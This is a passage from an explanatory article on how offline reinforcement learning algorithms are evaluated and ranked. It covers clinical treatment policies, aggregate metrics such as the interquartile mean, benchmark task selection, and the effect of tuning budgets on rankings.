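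Rhee concludes that the original reward mixed the severity of the stroke with the effect of treatment. It is less certain why adjusting the reward shrank the gap between the policies. Subtracting a number that depends only on a patient's condition on arrival lowers both policies' true values equally, so it can't change the true gap. The shrinkage therefore suggests errors in learning or evaluating the policy. The original reward also had an extra penalty for death that the adjusted one lacked, which may explain part of the change. Either way, the apparent gain depended on details of the reward that should hardly matter if the new treatments were better.

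In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that learned policies avoided aggressive treatment because the patients who received it were more likely to die. They changed the learning method to reduce this bias and had it offer several treatments, marking those that were rare in the data.

Other benchmarks test policies on simulated patients. *DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides a platform for this, and *EpiCare* tests offline RL algorithms and off-policy estimators in simulated courses of care. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on fixed datasets and then runs them in its simulator. There, CQL achieved its best organ-failure scores with policies tailored to individual patients, but policies for groups of patients did worse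 than a single policy for everyone. These simulators can respond to every treatment without a filling rule because their designers specified all of the dynamics. The results therefore depend on how closely those dynamics match real patients.

Evaluators can also check a policy's recommendations without estimating their effects. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, engineers and clinicians retrained the AI Clinician with penalties for unsafe decisions. The new policy made fewer unsafe recommendations than the original policy or human clinicians, and its expected survival rate remained high. The survival rate is still an estimate with all the problems described above. The count of unsafe recommendations is easier to trust because it requires only a definition of "unsafe" and the patients' recorded conditions, not a guess about what would have happened to them.

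## How much does the ranking depend on the choice of tasks and on tuning?

Although a hospital needs a policy that works in one environment, papers that propose a general algorithm usually rank it by its average score over a suite of tasks. The ranking therefore depends on which tasks the suite contains and how the researchers combine the scores, as well as on how many settings they tried for each algorithm.

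Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), in *CORL*, ran ten algorithms on 30 D4RL datasets. These are the average normalized scores of five of them, with the number of datasets in each group:

| Algorithm | Locomotion (9) | Point mazes (3) | Ant mazes (6) | Robotic hand (12) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 89.7 | 96.8 | 78.4 | 59.4 | 76.0 |
| AWAC | 79.4 | 121.9 | 18.6 | 55.7 | 62.0 |
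| IQL | 81.6 | 46.2 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 61.9 |
| SAC-N | 83.5 | 141.3 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 44.2 |
| EDAC | 92.9 | 82.6 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 43.7 |

EDAC is the best of the ten on locomotion and fails completely in the ant mazes. AWAC and IQL tie overall, but the tie depends on the mix of tasks. Without the point mazes, IQL would lead by 8 points, and without the ant mazes, AWAC would lead by 10. ReBRAC, the predecessor of ReBRAC-v2, would stay first whichever of the four groups one left out, so its lead is much less fragile. (Four of the five people who wrote *CORL* also developed ReBRAC.)

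### Combining scores from many tasks

A plain mean can depend on a single task with an extreme score. The median has the opposite weakness, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the tasks without changing it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend other measures. Suppose three algorithms have one run on each of eight tasks, and an expert would score 1:

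| Algorithm | Scores on tasks 1 to 8 | Mean | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

C has the best mean, A the best interquartile mean and B the best (lowest) optimality gap.

- **Interquartile mean (IQM).** This pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. C's score of 5 no longer counts, but neither do A's two complete failures. A would have the same IQM if it had scored 0.9 on those tasks.
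- **Optimality gap.** This is the average shortfall from a target, usually 1, or the average of max(1 − x, 0) over all scores x. It counts A's failures in full but ignores anything above the target, so C's 5 is worth no more than a 1.
- **Performance profile.** This is a curve that gives, for every score τ, the share of runs above τ. At τ = 0.6 the share is 75% for A and 100% for B, while at τ = 0.85 it is 75% for A and 0% for B. The curves cross, so neither algorithm is better throughout. A profile hides which tasks the scores came from, and two algorithms that succeed on opposite halves of a suite can have the same one.
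- **Probability of improvement.** This is the chance that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task, 75% for A over B. It ignores the margins. A's six wins are by 0.1 or 0.2, and its two losses are by 0.7.

Aggregate scores need a margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues calculate it by repeatedly resampling the training runs within each task. They trained five online algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found that comparing algorithms reliably by median score took about 50 to 100 runs, while most papers used 3 to 10. With the same number of runs, the interquartile mean (IQM) had a much narrower margin of error than the median.

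### The JumpStart study

In September 2026, Omi and colleagues published JumpStart, the study of 162,864 policies, which took nearly a million GPU-hours. It covers 114 datasets, 57 with continuous actions (mazes, a kitchen, a robotic hand and locomotion) and 57 from Atari games. It tests ten algorithms on the continuous datasets and five on Atari, usually with about 200 settings per algorithm and dataset.

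ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, ranked first on the continuous datasets by both IQM and optimality gap. It also led in the ant mazes and the kitchen, but BCQ led in the point mazes and Decision Transformer led on the robotic hand. On locomotion, IQL ranked first by IQM and ACT ranked first by optimality gap.

On Atari, cloning the best episodes had the highest IQM, at 0.99, followed by plain cloning (0.95), CQL (0.91), Decision Transformer (0.84) and BCQ (0.05). The margins of error are about 0.1, so the top three are close to a tie. A single well-trained policy produced all the data for each game, which gave the imitation methods good behavior to copy.

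The scale favors imitation too, because a score of 1 means only that a policy did as well as its data. One dataset comes from a half-trained policy that balances a pole on a cart. BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC scored 11.13 on it, while ACT scored 1.50. In a plain mean over 57 datasets, this dataset alone would put each of the three 0.17 ahead of ACT. But all four have an optimality gap of zero on it, and the IQM discards the 11.13 with the rest of the top quarter of scores. ACT's first place is therefore better evidence that it reliably matches its data than that it improves on them.

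Omi and colleagues left out datasets that every method they tested solved trivially, and they excluded five Atari games with almost no reward from their analysis. A dataset on which all methods tie doesn't favor any of them, but including it would have brought their average scores closer together and, in any small selection, taken the place of a more informative dataset. Rankings on an unfiltered suite would probably be less stable than theirs.

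Many methods are still tied. On the 28 MuJoCo locomotion and control datasets, which make up almost half of the continuous datasets, seven methods have IQMs between 1.02 and 1.04. The six ant-maze datasets separate methods much better, with IQMs of almost 0 for CQL, 0.22 for cloning and 0.88 for ACT.

### How often a different selection changes the winner

Before JumpStart, *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) argued that the choice of tasks can decide which method looks best, whatever its other merits. One of its examples was *RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues), a suite for offline RL. It used published scores to compare the ranking of seven algorithms on each task with their ranking on the whole suite. The average Kendall's tau was about 0.49 for 46 Atari games and 0.54 for nine control tasks, so on average a single task put roughly a quarter of the pairs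 of algorithms in a different order from the suite. Rankings by mean and by median also differed.

Nobody would judge an algorithm by one task, though, so the more practical question is how far a typical small suite can mislead. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of each of four sizes from their 57 continuous datasets. They counted how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first by both IQM and optimality gap:

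| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the rate was about 10%. The original evaluation of Decision Transformer on continuous control used 12 robot-dataset combinations, so these sizes are realistic.

These rates probably underestimate how often a different choice of tasks would change the winner. A subset counted only if both measures gave the same new winner. The subsets also came from the same 57 datasets as the full ranking, so a subset of 20 contains more than a third of the data behind that ranking. Twenty entirely new tasks would probably change the winner more often.

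Deliberate selection of datasets is a bigger danger than an unlucky choice. Someone who tried ten random subsets of 12 datasets would have a 93% chance of finding at least one with a different winner. Among their 8,000 subsets, Omi and colleagues found a 12-dataset subset in which ACT was clearly first, a 10-dataset subset in which Decision Transformer was, and another 12-dataset subset in which BCQ was. A reader who saw only one of these tables would have no reason to suspect that the datasets had been selected to favor the winner.

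### Rankings across sources of data

Omi and colleagues also grouped the continuous datasets by source: trained policies (32 datasets), scripts (8), people (7), a planner combined with a trained policy (6), and cloned policies (4). They ranked the algorithms within each group and compared the rankings. The average tau between two groups was 0.17 by IQM and 0.16 by optimality gap, so on average two groups ranked only about 58% of algorithm pairs in the same order.

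Random groups of the same sizes also disagreed, with an average tau of about 0.26, or agreement on 63% of pairs. The source of the data therefore seems to add only a little to the disagreement expected from small groups.

Even that addition may come from the tasks themselves. The planner and trained policy produced the ant-maze data and nothing else, and the scripts produced only the point-maze data. Only the robotic hand has the same tasks with several sources. These are the scores of four methods on opening a door with it:

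| Source of the data | Cloning of best episodes | BCQ | Decision Transformer | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Cloned policy, mixed with its training data | 0.71 | 0.15 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| People | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

The four methods tie on the expert data, but Decision Transformer scores highest on the cloned data and ACT scores highest on the human data. The human dataset has only 25 demonstrations, so its size may matter as much as its source. Still, all three rows use the same hand and door, and a benchmark with only expert data would not have shown these differences.

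Some of this variation is predictable. Omi and colleagues trained a model to recommend three algorithms from a dataset's properties, mainly its source and the length of its episodes. In environments the model had not seen, its three recommendations included the best-performing algorithm on 63% of datasets, compared with 47% for the three algorithms with the best average scores.

### What tuning does to the ranking

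In JumpStart, scores varied more across settings than across seeds in 92% of combinations. That share falls to 83% when outlying settings are excluded, and among the best quarter of settings the two kinds of variation are about equal. Running more seeds with a poorly chosen setting therefore gives a more precise estimate of the score at that setting, but doesn't show how well the method would score with a better one.

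On the continuous datasets, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher who stops tuning once the scores level off may have good policies but rank the algorithms wrongly. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking was nearly stable after 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept rising.

Tuning can also reverse published results. Omi and colleagues ran the original code of several algorithms on 49 datasets, using published settings or the closest available. BCQ beat IQL in those runs but lost to it after tuning. Cloning had averaged only 38 in *CORL*, close to the bottom, but ranked around the middle on JumpStart's continuous datasets. Tuning probably explains only part of that difference, since the two studies also used different datasets and scales.

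Researchers may not think of some influential settings, such as network size, as part of tuning. Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained three algorithms on data that mixed several tasks. The algorithms' average scores were between 69 and 73 with the small networks common in the field, and between 92 and 93 with larger ones. Network size thus mattered far more than the choice among these algorithms, and a comparison between one algorithm with a large network and another with a small one would mostly have measured the effect of network size.

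### Tuning by running policies

Omi and colleagues ran 200 policies for 100 episodes each to find the best of 200 settings, which took 20,000 episodes in the environment for one algorithm on one dataset. This is a reasonable way to learn what an algorithm can achieve, but it is impossible in a truly offline application. Gulcehre and colleagues had warned that choosing settings this way gives overly optimistic scores and favors methods with more settings to tune.

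The ranking of two algorithms may depend on how many policies one can run. Suppose algorithm X scores 60 with every setting, while algorithm Y scores 80 with half of its settings and 30 with the other half. If one can run only one policy, X is better on average, because Y averages 55. But if one can run two of Y's policies and keep the better one, Y scores 80 three times out of four and averages 67.5, which is higher than X's 60.

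Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, proposed to report this average for every budget. If N trained policies have scores v₁ to v_N, from lowest to highest, the expected best of B policies picked at random is

the sum over i of vᵢ × [(i/N)^B − ((i − 1)/N)^B]

The calculation uses the scores from an ordinary search over settings, so it needs no extra training. Applied to another group's published results for the hopper, it gave these returns:

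| Policies run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1794 | 2057 | 2179 | – | – | – | – |
| CQL | 1773 | 1954 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2603 | 2832 |

That group had tried 30 settings for CQL and only three for cloning. A conventional table would show CQL winning by 2832 to 2179, but with three policies each, cloning is ahead by 107. More settings might have improved cloning too, so the conventional comparison does not separate the quality of the algorithms from the effort spent tuning them. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then tuned cloning and two offline RL algorithms with equal searches on simulated energy management, stock trading and industrial control. Cloning was again competitive when only a few policies could be run.

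The experiments also compared using the logged data to choose which policies to run with choosing them at random. No selection method was best everywhere, and random selection sometimes did as well as any other, especially with small budgets.

The method measures the best policy found and ignores any harm the others cause during testing, so Kurenkov and Kolesnikov consider it of limited use where failures are dangerous. It also assumes that running a policy reveals its true average performance, but measuring it may take hundreds of episodes.

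Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, therefore count episodes instead of policies. They also define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting, because a researcher who changes the range for every task is in effect comparing a different method each time. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the fixed range, and record many episodes of each.
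2. Pick eight of the 20 and simulate a tester who runs one episode at a time. The tester favors policies that have done well so far or have had few trials.
3. After each episode, note the true average of the policy that currently looks best. Repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the average against the number of episodes.

None of the ten algorithms tested did well on all nine D4RL datasets. ReBRAC was the best at some budget on five datasets, and IQL was on four. None of the three methods that learn a model of the environment ranked above sixth or beat behavioral cloning on any dataset outside locomotion. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion.

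Extra episodes sometimes led the tester to choose a worse policy. Suppose a reliable policy always scores 90, while several erratic ones score 100 in 30% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 58. After one episode each of the reliable policy and one erratic policy, the tester prefers the erratic one 30% of the time. With five erratic policies, the chance that at least one scores 100 is 83%, and the average true score of the tester's choice falls from 80 to 63. The tester can correct this mistake only by running more episodes of the same policies. Jackson and colleagues found such "distractor policies" among those that ReBRAC had trained on the hopper's medium data.

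They also used their results to design a new algorithm, TD3-AWR, which combines parts of ReBRAC and IQL. It beat ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets and IQL on seven. But they chose the combination based on results from the same nine datasets, so a test on other datasets would be stronger evidence.

Better default settings help people who can't run any policies before choosing one. Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of configurations for each algorithm in other environments and used the median value of each setting as the new default. In 25 environments not used to choose these defaults, six algorithms had an IQM of 0.47 with a standard software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults and 0.93 with full tuning. The new defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of full tuning without running any policies in the new environment.

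### Choosing tasks for a comparison

Researchers should choose their tasks before seeing how their own method performs. If they want to drop tasks that are too easy or too hard, they can set a rule in advance, apply it using existing methods, and name the dropped tasks. Gulcehre and colleagues also divided their tasks in advance by how settings may be chosen. Researchers may choose settings by running policies on nine of the 46 Atari games and five of the nine control tasks, but must choose without doing so on the rest.

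The list should include several sources of data, preferably for the same task, as with the robotic hand. Ten more walking-robot datasets would add less, because most methods already tie on them. A paper that can only test on part of a larger suite should say so, because the results may not hold for the rest. ReBRAC-v2, for example, did much worse on the rest of OGBench than on the common 50 tasks.

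If a paper reports scores for every task, and ideally for every run, readers can recompute the ranking on the tasks that resemble their own. For example, an average in which more than half of the datasets come from trained policies is of little use to someone with human demonstrations.

With per-task scores, one can also estimate how often a different selection of tasks would change the winner. One can draw a few thousand random subsets of half the tasks, rank the algorithms on each, and report the share in which the overall winner loses first place. This requires no new training. Since datasets for the same robot tend to favor the same algorithms, leaving out whole groups of related tasks at a time is safer. In the *CORL* table, leaving out groups supports ReBRAC's first place and shows that the order of AWAC and IQL depends on whether the mazes are included.

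A paper that compares algorithms should try the same number of settings for each and plot scores against the number of policies or episodes used to choose among those settings. A reader who can run only three trials can then see which algorithm does best with three, even if a different one does best with thirty.
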